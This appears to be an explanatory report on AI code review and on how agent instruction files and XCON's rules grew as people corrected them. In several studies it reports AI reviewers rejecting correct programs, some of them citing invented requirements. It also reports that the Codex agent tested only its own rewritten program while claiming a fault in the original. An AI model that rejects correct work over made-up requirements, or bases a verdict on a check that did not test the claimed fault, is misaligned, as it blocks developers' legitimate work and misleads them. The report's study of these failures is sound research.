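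Reviewing in a fresh session helped little in an experiment by Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. The same model's reviews had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, and the difference was not significant. A second review in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

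Changing the model had a clearer effect on which errors the reviews found. When two fresh sessions of Opus reviewed the same text, both found about 52% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. The overlap between Opus and GPT-5.4 was 46%. Together, one review by each model found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Opus. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the benefit probably came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

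Even the two models in the mixed pair missed many of the same errors. Separately, they found 56 and 64 errors, and together they found 85. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 together. Some of this overlap may occur only because certain errors are hard for any reviewer to find. The data are also weaker than 900 sessions would suggest, because Song had no raw output for the reviews by Opus and nobody checked by hand whether the software matched findings to errors correctly.

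Larger comparisons also show shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, which is a reason to use another company's model as the reviewer. They were also more strongly correlated between accurate models, so switching companies may help less as models improve. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the blind spot.

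Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces new mistakes. Of 1,995 false alarms from the outside reviewers in Song's experiment, a keyword search attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of those, the reviewer wrongly objected that a tool or feature did not exist.

### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer agent can miss faults, which leaves a team roughly where it started, or reject correct work, which creates new problems. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (March 2026) measured both errors on more than 700 pairs of short Python programs, with one program in each pair labelled correct and the other containing a fault. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation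 and a corrected program.

Prompts that asked for more than a verdict led to more rejections. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks, rose from 26.2% when the prompt asked only for a verdict to 73.2% when it asked for the most. Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given for about 4,190 false rejections. Of these, 48% were supposed logic errors, often without an input that would expose the error, 14% were invented requirements, and few were objections to style.

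In November 2026 Farrag repeated the study with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the labels, many of which were wrong. For MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 of the faulty ones. The benchmark's 533 pairs came from only 91 requirements, so eight programs that were labelled correct but failed stronger tests were counted 46 times in total. One requirement was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. It gave 4 as the answer for 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

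Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests. He then compared disputed programs with their requirements and found that 79 of the remaining programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs, so reviewers that rejected these programs had often been right.

| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
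| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six current models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

With the corrected labels, the richer prompt added 2.2 points to false rejection, much less than the 18.8 points in the original study. Bad labels explain only part of the change, because the increase also shrank between the first two rows of the table, which use the same labels and scoring. The models and settings such as the amount of randomness differed between those rows, so it is unclear how much of that drop reflects better models. The rates in the last row may be slightly too low. Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected, so some faulty programs that every reviewer accepted probably still count as correct.

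False acceptance was 1.0% for the bare verdict and 0.8% for the fuller review, so asking for more text barely changed how many faults the reviewers caught. The advantage of the fuller review is that a developer can test its proposed fix. When the reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. When they rejected a program that still counted as correct after the label corrections, 29% of their edits broke it or did not run, so a pipeline that applied such edits automatically would break some working programs.

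### Giving the reviewer test results

Running the programs did little to reduce false alarms. Farrag showed the reviewers what each program returned for the examples printed in its requirement. With the corrected labels, false rejection fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Passing a few examples doesn't rule out a fault elsewhere, and the reviewers may have objected to cases that the examples did not cover.

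More complete test results can help reviewers more. Farrag cites an experiment in which reviewers saw the official test results for a coding agent's patches. Five of the six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. But these results come close to giving the reviewer the answer, so a team with tests that good could use them to accept or reject patches without paying for a reviewer.

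A reviewer agent that is allowed to run code may still not get useful results from doing so. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the faulty ones but rejected 18% of those labelled correct. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. This tested the correction but not the fault the agent claimed to have found. Ordinary software that always runs the original program would avoid this problem.

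Jin and Chen propose a filter that checks a reviewer's rejection by running the original program and the reviewer's fix on the same inputs. The filter overturns the rejection if both behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. On Farrag's Python programs, before the final label corrections, the filter reduced the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6% but raised the false acceptance rate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

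### How often a warning is right

The error rates alone do not tell a developer how far to trust a warning, because that also depends on how common faults are. If a share $\pi$ of programs is faulty, and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the correct ones, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

For the review with an explanation and fix, $d$ is 99.2% and $f$ is 5.9%. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, the reviewer flags an average of 9.9 of them and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about 65% of its warnings are right. If only two are faulty, it flags an average of nearly two faulty programs and 5.8 correct ones, so about 26% of its warnings are right.

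| Faulty programs per 100 | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision | Precision of the bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 26% | 35% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. If a team's written rules reduce its agents' mistakes, a larger share of the reviewer's warnings will be false, and people may start to ignore them. A team can limit this by reviewing only the kinds of work where mistakes are still common.

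### Real pull requests

Farrag's reviewers caught 99% of the faults because the programs were short, each had a complete written requirement, and most faults were planted. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude models on real repairs to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Coding agents had written the 90 patches. All of them passed the standard tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run code.

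Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku 5.5 accepted 78% and 51%. Across the three models and three effort settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. These results differ from Farrag's partly because the standard tests had already removed the more obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may also not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Still, a team needs a reviewer for these faults because its tests do not catch them.

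In ordinary work, a reviewer must find the faults in a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) without a list of them to confirm or reject. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this by researchers at Alibaba and two Chinese universities. Fixed rules determine which files to review and what to look for, so the same pull request always gets the same assignments. A separate agent then reviews each file and can search the rest of the codebase with a small set of tools.

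Another model call filters the comments. It reads only the changed lines, not the first agent's exploration, and deletes a comment only if those lines contradict it. It keeps comments that depend on code elsewhere, since the first agent may have had good evidence for them. The filter cannot add comments, so it cannot introduce false alarms or recover faults that the search missed.

On 200 real pull requests with 1,505 reference findings, the system made far fewer comments than Claude Code's built-in review with the same model:

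| System | Model | Comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | Opus 4.6 | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| OpenCodeReview | Opus 4.8 | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| OpenCodeReview | GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

OpenCodeReview was more precise than Claude Code with every model, and with Opus 4.6 it used about a fifteenth as many tokens. Li and colleagues credit much of the precision to the filter. But they compared whole systems, which also differ in their tools and how they divide the work, so the results don't isolate the filter's effect.

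The low percentages partly reflect how researchers compiled the reference findings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 391 of the findings in *AACR-Bench* from people's comments on the pull requests. Six language models generated the other 1,114, which 80 engineers then helped to check. A valid comment about a fault missing from this list counts as a false alarm. If half of the unmatched comments from OpenCodeReview with Opus 4.6 were valid, its precision would be 67% instead of 34%.

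The measured recall could also be too high, because the list omits any fault that neither the human reviewers nor the six models noticed. Most of the findings came from models, so the list may also favour faults that models find easily. Some of the same people worked on the benchmark and on OpenCodeReview. Two systems generated the findings, an internal review system and Claude Code, so any resulting advantage may have gone to both sides.

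Real review often depends on code outside the change. About half of the benchmark's findings require reading the rest of the file or other parts of the codebase. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing item that the pull request did not touch, such as a function the author could have reused. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines could make these comments only by guessing.

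### Anthropic's figures for Code Review

Anthropic runs a more expensive version of the search-and-verify design on nearly all of its own pull requests. Its *Code Review* documentation describes several agents that each look for a different class of fault. A verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves, and the system removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. Teams can put their own rules in REVIEW.md, which every reviewing agent receives as its highest-priority instructions. The reviewer also reads CLAUDE.md and by default reports new violations of its rules as minor. A correction in CLAUDE.md can therefore apply both when an agent writes code and when the reviewer checks it.

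Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted its Code Review tool. The tool reported findings on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, 7.5 on average, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines. In one case, it warned that a routine-looking one-line change would break a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, compared with about nine cents for a review by Opus 5.5 in the Django experiment.

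According to Anthropic, engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%. In the public product, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but developers don't have to use them and can merge the change without answering. If Anthropic's engineers had the same choice, they may have left many wrong findings unmarked. For example, if a fifth of all findings were wrong and engineers marked one in 25 of those, they would have marked only 0.8% of all findings as incorrect.

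The figure also leaves out missed faults, because an engineer cannot mark a finding the tool never made. The rise from 16% to 54% doesn't show how many of the additional comments prevented a failure. The product's dashboard counts comments that developers resolved by changing the code, which is better evidence that they found a comment useful, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that count. To measure precision, the company could have engineers judge a random sample of findings, including those nobody answered. To estimate recall, it would need to search separately for faults or record the failures that reached users after a review.

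### The caching bug

One such failure followed a change Anthropic made to Claude Code on March 26, 2026, within weeks of the announcement. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted that reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

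The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it arose from the interaction of the interface to the model, the feature that stores the model's reasoning, and Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

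During the investigation that also uncovered the harmful length limit, Anthropic ran Code Review again on the pull requests that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the repositories needed to understand the change, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a newer model can catch a bug that people and earlier reviewers missed, if it can read the relevant code. But the test covered only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which pull requests to examine and which repositories to supply. It did not report how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised. Anthropic has since begun letting Code Review read additional repositories, so that a reviewer can have this context before anyone knows about a bug.

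## What the histories of instruction files show

The agents in Code Review read CLAUDE.md as well as the code, so a faulty rule in that file can mislead both the agent that writes a change and the agents that check it. Because public repositories keep every past version of such files, researchers can trace when someone added a rule and whether anyone later removed it, across far more teams than the Microsoft report covers.

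### Growth, rewrites and regrowth

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, August 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The list of repositories came from *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier survey of instruction files. Each clause telling the agent to do something counted as one instruction; headings, tables and code were left out. Software compared each version of a file with the next, matching instructions first by identical wording and then by similar wording. Old instructions without a match counted as deleted, and new ones without a match counted as added. On 50 hand-labelled changes, all of the software's matches were correct, and it found 93% of the true matches.

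The number of instructions per file rose by 226% on average, to more than three times the original count. A minority of fast-growing files raised the average, and the median file grew by only about 19%. Among repositories with more than one version of a file, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them. Chakrabarti's claim that these files "grow without bound" fits some of them much better than others. At the end of the records, the median file had 39 instructions and one in ten had at least 131, which matters because models tend to follow rules less consistently as rules accumulate.

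Many instruction files hardly change. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit (saved set of changes). Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found only one recorded change for 40.4% of 448 files. When people do edit these files, they mostly add to them, as engineers did for years with XCON, an expert system for configuring computer orders. The 448 files gained 4,297 headings and lost 1,099, and additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 categories of content. These counts come only from pull requests that coding agents submitted, so they miss other edits.

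People also tend to correct an agent by adding a rule. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 83 projects and classified the reasons for 511 rule changes. Of the 32 changes meant to correct an agent's error, 22 added a rule and seven reworded one. Only nine of the 511 changes removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant.

In the same study, 78% of 99 surveyed developers said they change rules to correct AI errors, although corrections made up only 6% of the classified changes. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating errors better than routine additions. Many corrections may also look like ordinary background information because the commits don't record the errors that prompted them.

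Cai and colleagues also checked whether projects followed 160 new or changed rules. Average compliance in the projects' code and documents rose from 49% before the change to 72% afterwards, then fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits. The study had no comparison group, and developers may have adapted the code to the rule themselves in the same commit, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents' behaviour changed.

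Most deleted instructions are removed in bulk. Chakrabarti defined a rewrite as a commit that removes at least 75% of the instructions in a file that has five or more. The 1,077 rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all removals. A typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and 31% of rewrites left the file empty. About 5% of the commit messages mentioned that the file had grown too long or needed trimming, and none mentioned that it had stopped working. This is weak support for the paper's claim that prompts grow until agents become "non-functional".

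Only 52 files had a long enough history to follow for ten commits on either side of their first rewrite. They grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% per commit after it, but the later rate starts from a much smaller file. For a file with 100 instructions just before the rewrite, the medians are 79 instructions ten commits earlier, 27 right after the rewrite and 39 ten commits later. That is a gain of 21 instructions before the rewrite and only 12 after it. Some of the regrowth undid the rewrites. Of the added instructions that repeated an earlier one, 60% restored something a rewrite had removed.

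### Why deleting a rule is harder than adding one

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to lost information. The person who adds a rule after an agent makes a mistake knows what went wrong, but usually writes down only the rule, so later maintainers don't know which failure prompted it. Deleting a necessary rule can bring back a mistake that everyone notices, whereas hardly anyone notices the small burden an unnecessary rule adds to every session. Maintainers therefore leave the rule in place, and someone adds another after the next mistake.

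When nobody recorded why a rule was added, a maintainer can delete it and test whether the error returns, but this test can mislead if rules overlap. If the shop's prompt contains both "The refund period is 14 days" and "Never promise a refund after two weeks", deleting either one changes nothing, because the other still prevents the error. A maintainer who tests each deletion separately might then delete both and bring back the wrong refund period.

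To find every such overlap, the maintainer would have to test every possible selection of rules. Each rule is either in or out, so a file with $n$ rules has $2^n$ selections, which is about 550 billion for the median file's 39 rules. If the file recorded why each rule exists, the maintainer would only have to check whether each reason still holds.

A maintainer could delete rules safely without running all those tests, although finding the smallest file that works may require them. The maintainer would delete one rule, test the file, and restore the rule if something fails before trying the next. The first refund rule would already be gone when the second is tested, so deleting the second would cause a failure and the maintainer would restore it. This takes $n$ rounds of testing instead of $2^n$.

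Even $n$ rounds may be too expensive when mistakes are rare. If testing each rule takes about 190 relevant tasks with the rule and 190 without it, as in the earlier example, testing 39 rules would take nearly 15,000 runs. Few teams would pay for that many runs just to shorten a file.

Leaving an outdated rule in place also causes problems. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* reports that Claude Code usually followed the outdated file, despite pointing out the conflict with the code in 79 of 80 runs. A repository can also have several instruction files that need the same correction. Shanto and colleagues describe Dawarich, a location-tracking app whose AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires Biome.

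### A model of forgetting

If maintainers gradually lose the reasons for rules, they should delete old rules less often than new ones. Chakrabarti found this pattern and fitted a simple model to it. Let $a$ be a rule's age, counted in commits that change the file. The chance that someone deletes the rule at that age is

$$h(a) = s \cdot r(a), \qquad r(a) = e^{-ba}$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the rule is unnecessary, $r(a)$ is the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for it, and $b$ is the speed of forgetting. The fitted values are $s = 0.072$ and $b = 0.222$, so $r(a)$ halves every $\ln 2 / b = 3.1$ commits. The share of rules that nobody ever deletes is the chance of surviving every commit in turn:

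$$S_{\infty} = (1-h(1))\,(1-h(2))\,(1-h(3))\cdots \approx 0.745$$

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion at that age | Share of rules still in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 84% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 77% |
| No limit | Approaches zero | 74.5% |

If a team adds ten rules per commit, the model predicts that seven or eight will stay forever, so the file will grow at a steady rate even if the project's needs never change.

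The 74.5% applies only to a file that nobody rewrites. When rewrites are included, about half of the instructions in the study had disappeared by the end of the records. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Chakrabarti tried five, and the one above fitted best. With the next best, a Weibull curve, the rate at which rules are removed also falls with age, but slowly enough that every rule is eventually removed.

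### Other explanations for the pattern

Chakrabarti tested four other explanations against the same histories:

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | Older rules are more likely to be deleted | The chance falls with age |
| The project moves on to other concerns | The chance rises with age and doesn't depend on who is editing | It falls, and a rule's author is 1.33 times as likely as other people to delete it |
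| Weak rules go early and sturdy ones remain | The chance falls along a different curve | That curve fits worse |
| Maintainers have a fixed amount of time | The number of deletions stays flat as the file grows | Deletions increase, though more slowly than the file, and the chance still falls with age at a given file size |

The findings count clearly against the first two explanations as the main cause. Limited time may contribute, as Chakrabarti accepts. The early loss of weak rules is the hardest explanation to rule out. With the main estimation method, the forgetting curve scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, and the curve for weak rules scored below zero. With a second method, the scores were 0.66 and 0.54, a much less decisive difference.

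A more basic problem is that the histories show only $h(a)$, the product of $s$ and $r(a)$, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from each. The fit treats $s$ as constant and attributes the whole decline to forgetting. But $s$ may well fall with age, because people soon notice and remove new rules that do harm, so the rules that remain are more likely to be useful.

Ordinary program code shows a similar pattern. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, tracked individual lines of code in 89 projects and found in every one that older lines were less likely to change or disappear. In 81 projects, lines also had a shorter median life when their own author removed them than when someone else did. The researchers suggest that old lines may have proved useful, or that developers may not dare to touch them. Neither their data nor the instruction files can distinguish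 between these explanations. Authors delete their own rules more often, which fits the forgetting account, but they may just feel freer to delete their own work.

Only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's records contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Files that had ever contained such a phrase were rewritten a third less often, after accounting for file size and age. Teams that explain their rules may also be more careful in other ways, so an experiment is needed to isolate the effect of recording reasons.

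### Comments that record the reason

Chakrabarti built that experiment from IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing a certain number of sentences. The experiment hid the instructions and kept only a general description of each task. A model then had to rediscover them over many rounds:

1. One model, the executor, performs the task with the current prompt.
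2. A program checks a sample of the hidden requirements. It describes any failure only vaguely, for example that the word count is off.
3. Another model, the maintainer, which has no memory of earlier rounds, adds or deletes instructions.

In one version, the maintainer also attached a comment to every change. The comment recorded the failure behind the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, what would disprove that guess, and which guesses earlier rounds had ruled out. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the executor could not. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both maintainer and executor for 51 rounds on each of 184 tasks. The original instructions, which averaged 2.2 per task, were the reference for length.

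| Comments available to the maintainer | Instructions at the end | Excess over the reference | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| The reason for each instruction | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The comments removed almost all of the excess length without changing the share of requirements met. The executor met 85.6% of the requirements with the original instructions and 22.2% with an empty prompt. The prompts with comments therefore had the right length on average but often the wrong content. Many individual prompts also missed the right length. In shorter runs of 15 rounds, 39% of the prompts with comments matched the reference length, 46% were shorter, some of them empty, and 15% were longer.

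When maintainers wrote free-form explanations instead of filling in the comments' fixed fields, 99% of the reduction in prompt length disappeared, so a team that adds a short "because" to each rule should not expect the same result. Chakrabarti settled on the fixed form after trying at least five others, so its score may be partly due to selection. Comments from unrelated tasks also kept prompts short, but those prompts met about five percentage points fewer requirements, so length alone is a poor measure of prompt quality.

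Stronger maintainers wrote longer prompts. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Opus 5's prompts were 6.7 times as long as the reference, compared with 1.7 times for Haiku. Comments helped Opus more than Haiku. They raised the share of requirements met by 8.3 points and shortened the Opus prompts, though these were still about 3.2 times the reference length.

A small test used instruction files from 11 real projects, taken from just before someone rewrote them. One model read each project's history and reconstructed a reason for every instruction, and another used those reasons to shorten the file. Haiku then attempted 37 tasks with each version of the files. Two other models judged how well Haiku's work followed the instructions that remained after the project's own rewrite.

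| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Applicable instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Shortened by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Shortened by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports a 17.7% improvement over the rewritten files. The gain over the unchanged files was only 2.1 points, which could easily be chance with 11 files and a single run. The rewritten files were by far the shortest and scored lowest, so shortening a file does not in itself improve adherence.

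Teams that use Claude Code can already keep such comments. According to Anthropic, the software removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading the file into the model's context, but an agent that opens the file directly can still see them. The experiment hid comments from the executor in a similar way, and prompts grew longer when the executor could read them too. Teams may still not use the reasons they record. Microsoft's rules come with a rationale and a link to the original review comment, but the team rarely removes a rule.

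### Who reviews a change to the rules

A team can also stop a bad rule by reviewing it before it takes effect. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (November 2026), Yang, He and Zhou examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 popular repositories. They counted a review as substantive only if it made at least one critical point about the instruction file. They report that 71.9% of the pull requests had no substantive review, although their count of 792 that did implies 72.4%.

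In 949 cases, reviewers discussed the pull request but not the instruction file. This is understandable, since 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, usually code. Because the sample includes only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, the share without substantive review is probably higher among all changes to instruction files.

Reviewers matter more for instruction files than for code, because code can fail to compile or fail a test, while a written rule has no such check on its correctness. A team can run an agent on a set of tasks with and without a rule, but this measures the rule's effect, not whether it is true, current or necessary. The shop's tests could show that its assistant reliably quotes 14 days, but not that 14 days is still the policy.

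Software can catch some faults. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a checker that found references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 public repositories. Claude Code has an audit command that looks for missing files, contradictions and instructions written for older models. Neither tool can determine whether a project needs a particular rule.

Yang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers would raise the same concerns as people. They restored 446 pull requests to their state at the time of review, switched off web access and ran each product's built-in review once with the full repository available. Two people scored the AI reviews against 1,912 concerns from human reviewers, which the researchers had checked against the project and the author's response. A concern counted as recovered only if the scorer could quote a passage from the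 AI review that made the same point in the same direction, though the wording and proposed fix could differ.

| Reviewer | Model | Concerns recovered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 | 1.3% |
| All three combined | | 132 | 6.9% |

This recall measures agreement with particular human reviewers, which is not quite the same as finding faults, because the AI reviewers got no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised. Yang and colleagues did not measure precision. They also did not test how many of one person's concerns a second person would raise, so it is unclear what a good score would be. The built-in reviews probably also concentrate on code. About a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and did not address the instructions at all. A reviewer told specifically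 to question each rule might do better.

One of the errors that Yang and colleagues attribute to the AI reviewers is also doubtful. Codex and Claude Code both said that Java 25 was the latest long-term support version, whereas the human reviewer had confirmed Java 21. Java 25 became a long-term support release in September 2025, so the models' answer may have been correct when they gave it, though wrong as of the date of the pull request.

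Human and AI reviewers still differ greatly, most of all in how often they question whether a rule should exist. In ordinary reviews, 3.9% of human comments questioned whether a rule or file was warranted, compared with 0.2% of AI comments. But even human reviewers asked for more text more often than less. The reference list contains 648 concerns about missing content and 308 about trivial, unwarranted or repetitive content. Careful review can therefore make an instruction file longer as well as more accurate.

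## What expert systems showed about correction by adding rules

Expert systems, like instruction files, grew as people corrected them, but their maintainers could see exactly which rules had produced a wrong answer. Even so, a correction could change answers that had been right.

### How a rule engine works

An expert system keeps the facts of the current case in a working memory. In each cycle, the inference engine finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, chooses one, and fires it, which means carrying out that rule's actions. Choosing between matching rules is called conflict resolution. Firing a rule changes the facts, so different rules may match in the next cycle. The engine stops when no rule matches.

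Suppose the shop handled refunds with three such rules:

- Late: IF a refund request is open AND delivery was more than 14 days ago, THEN replace "request open" with "late request".
- Decline: IF there is a late request, THEN replace "late request" with "refund declined".
- Warranty: IF there is a late request AND the product is defective, THEN replace "late request" with "warranty claim opened".

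A customer asks for a refund on a defective kettle that arrived 20 days ago. The engine's trace, its record of the rules that fired, would look like this:

| Cycle | Status of the request | Rules that match | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request open | Late | Late |
| 2 | Late request | Decline, Warranty | Warranty |
| 3 | Warranty claim opened | None | None; the engine stops |

In the second cycle, the engine has to choose. OPS, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon University, uses several strategies for this, one of which favours special cases. If $F_D$ is the set of facts that Decline matches and $F_W$ the set that Warranty matches, then

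$$F_D \subset F_W \;\Rightarrow\; \text{fire Warranty}$$

Warranty matches every fact that Decline matches, plus the defect, so the engine fires it first as the more specific rule. Firing Warranty removes the "late request" fact, so Decline no longer matches. Otherwise, the engine would fire Decline too, and the customer would get two contradictory answers.

An employee who disagrees with the outcome can use the trace to find the cause. If the kettle works, someone entered a wrong fact. If it is defective but the warranty has run out, the Warranty rule lacks a condition.

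### XCON's growth

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most systems it sold were unique. A typical system had about 90 components, and orders often left out something necessary. Staff called technical editors worked out where each part went. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program to do this work. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon then built a program in OPS, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON.

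*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a version with 772 rules, 480 of them specifically about configuration. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) gives one XCON rule in plain English. The rule applies when the program is assigning power supplies. If a certain kind of module is in a cabinet with room for a power supply, and none is available, the rule finds one with the right voltage and frequency and adds it to the order.

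McDermott learned the basics from two manuals and a few days of instruction at Digital, and his prototype could configure simple orders. He then asked experts to look for mistakes in its output. For each mistake, he found the rule responsible, asked the expert what was wrong with its conditions, and either changed the rule or split it in two so that the program could distinguish situations it had treated alike. The experts often mentioned related knowledge as well, which led to more rules. After five months, the program had tripled in size. McDermott (1981) points out in *The Formative Years* that the special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

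| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | After the experts' corrections |
| June 1980 | About 500 | After a rewrite in a newer version of OPS |
| December 1980 | About 850 | After seven months of additions |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Used for all VAX-11 computers built in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years |

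The corrections had left XCON with many unnecessary rules, which McDermott's team removed in a rewrite in 1980. The team dropped about 100 rules that only tested whether a goal had been reached and 50 that looked up information about components. It eliminated another 150 by removing redundancy, replacing several narrow rules with a general one and simplifying the program's strategies. Even after the team added 50 new rules, the program was a third smaller and could do more. The work took four person-months, longer than McDermott had expected. He concluded that such a program has to grow piece by piece, because experts notice missing knowledge only when they see a mistake, but that this growth makes the rules harder to understand. He expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

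Correcting mistakes accounted for only part of the growth that followed. Of about 350 rules added between June and December 1980, roughly 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The others gave XCON new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room. About 50 of them responded to a factory manager's complaint that XCON always added missing components to an order. Digital had wanted XCON largely for that purpose, but factories built what they could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not assemble a system from a plan that included parts nobody had ordered. XCON had followed its rules correctly, and the rules had worked as intended.

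*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Many of these changes must have come from new products. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and its component database had grown from 420 entries to about 20,000.

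McDermott and the engineers who helped him got XCON ready for use in less than one person-year. To keep it running, Digital set up a group of 12: a manager, five people to maintain and develop the rules, three to collect data on components, and three to handle problem reports and make the program accessible to other departments. The rule maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in the language. Polit (1984), a Digital employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over maintenance. Digital later trained maintainers for its expert systems with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of such a system.

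### How often XCON was right

In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's configurations of 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 orders (76%) were correct, just above the 75% that McDermott had promised. Ten of the mistakes concerned details too fine for the human editors to work out. The experts checked the orders in groups of ten, and the developers fixed the mistakes from each group before XCON configured the next, so the test doesn't measure the accuracy of any single version.

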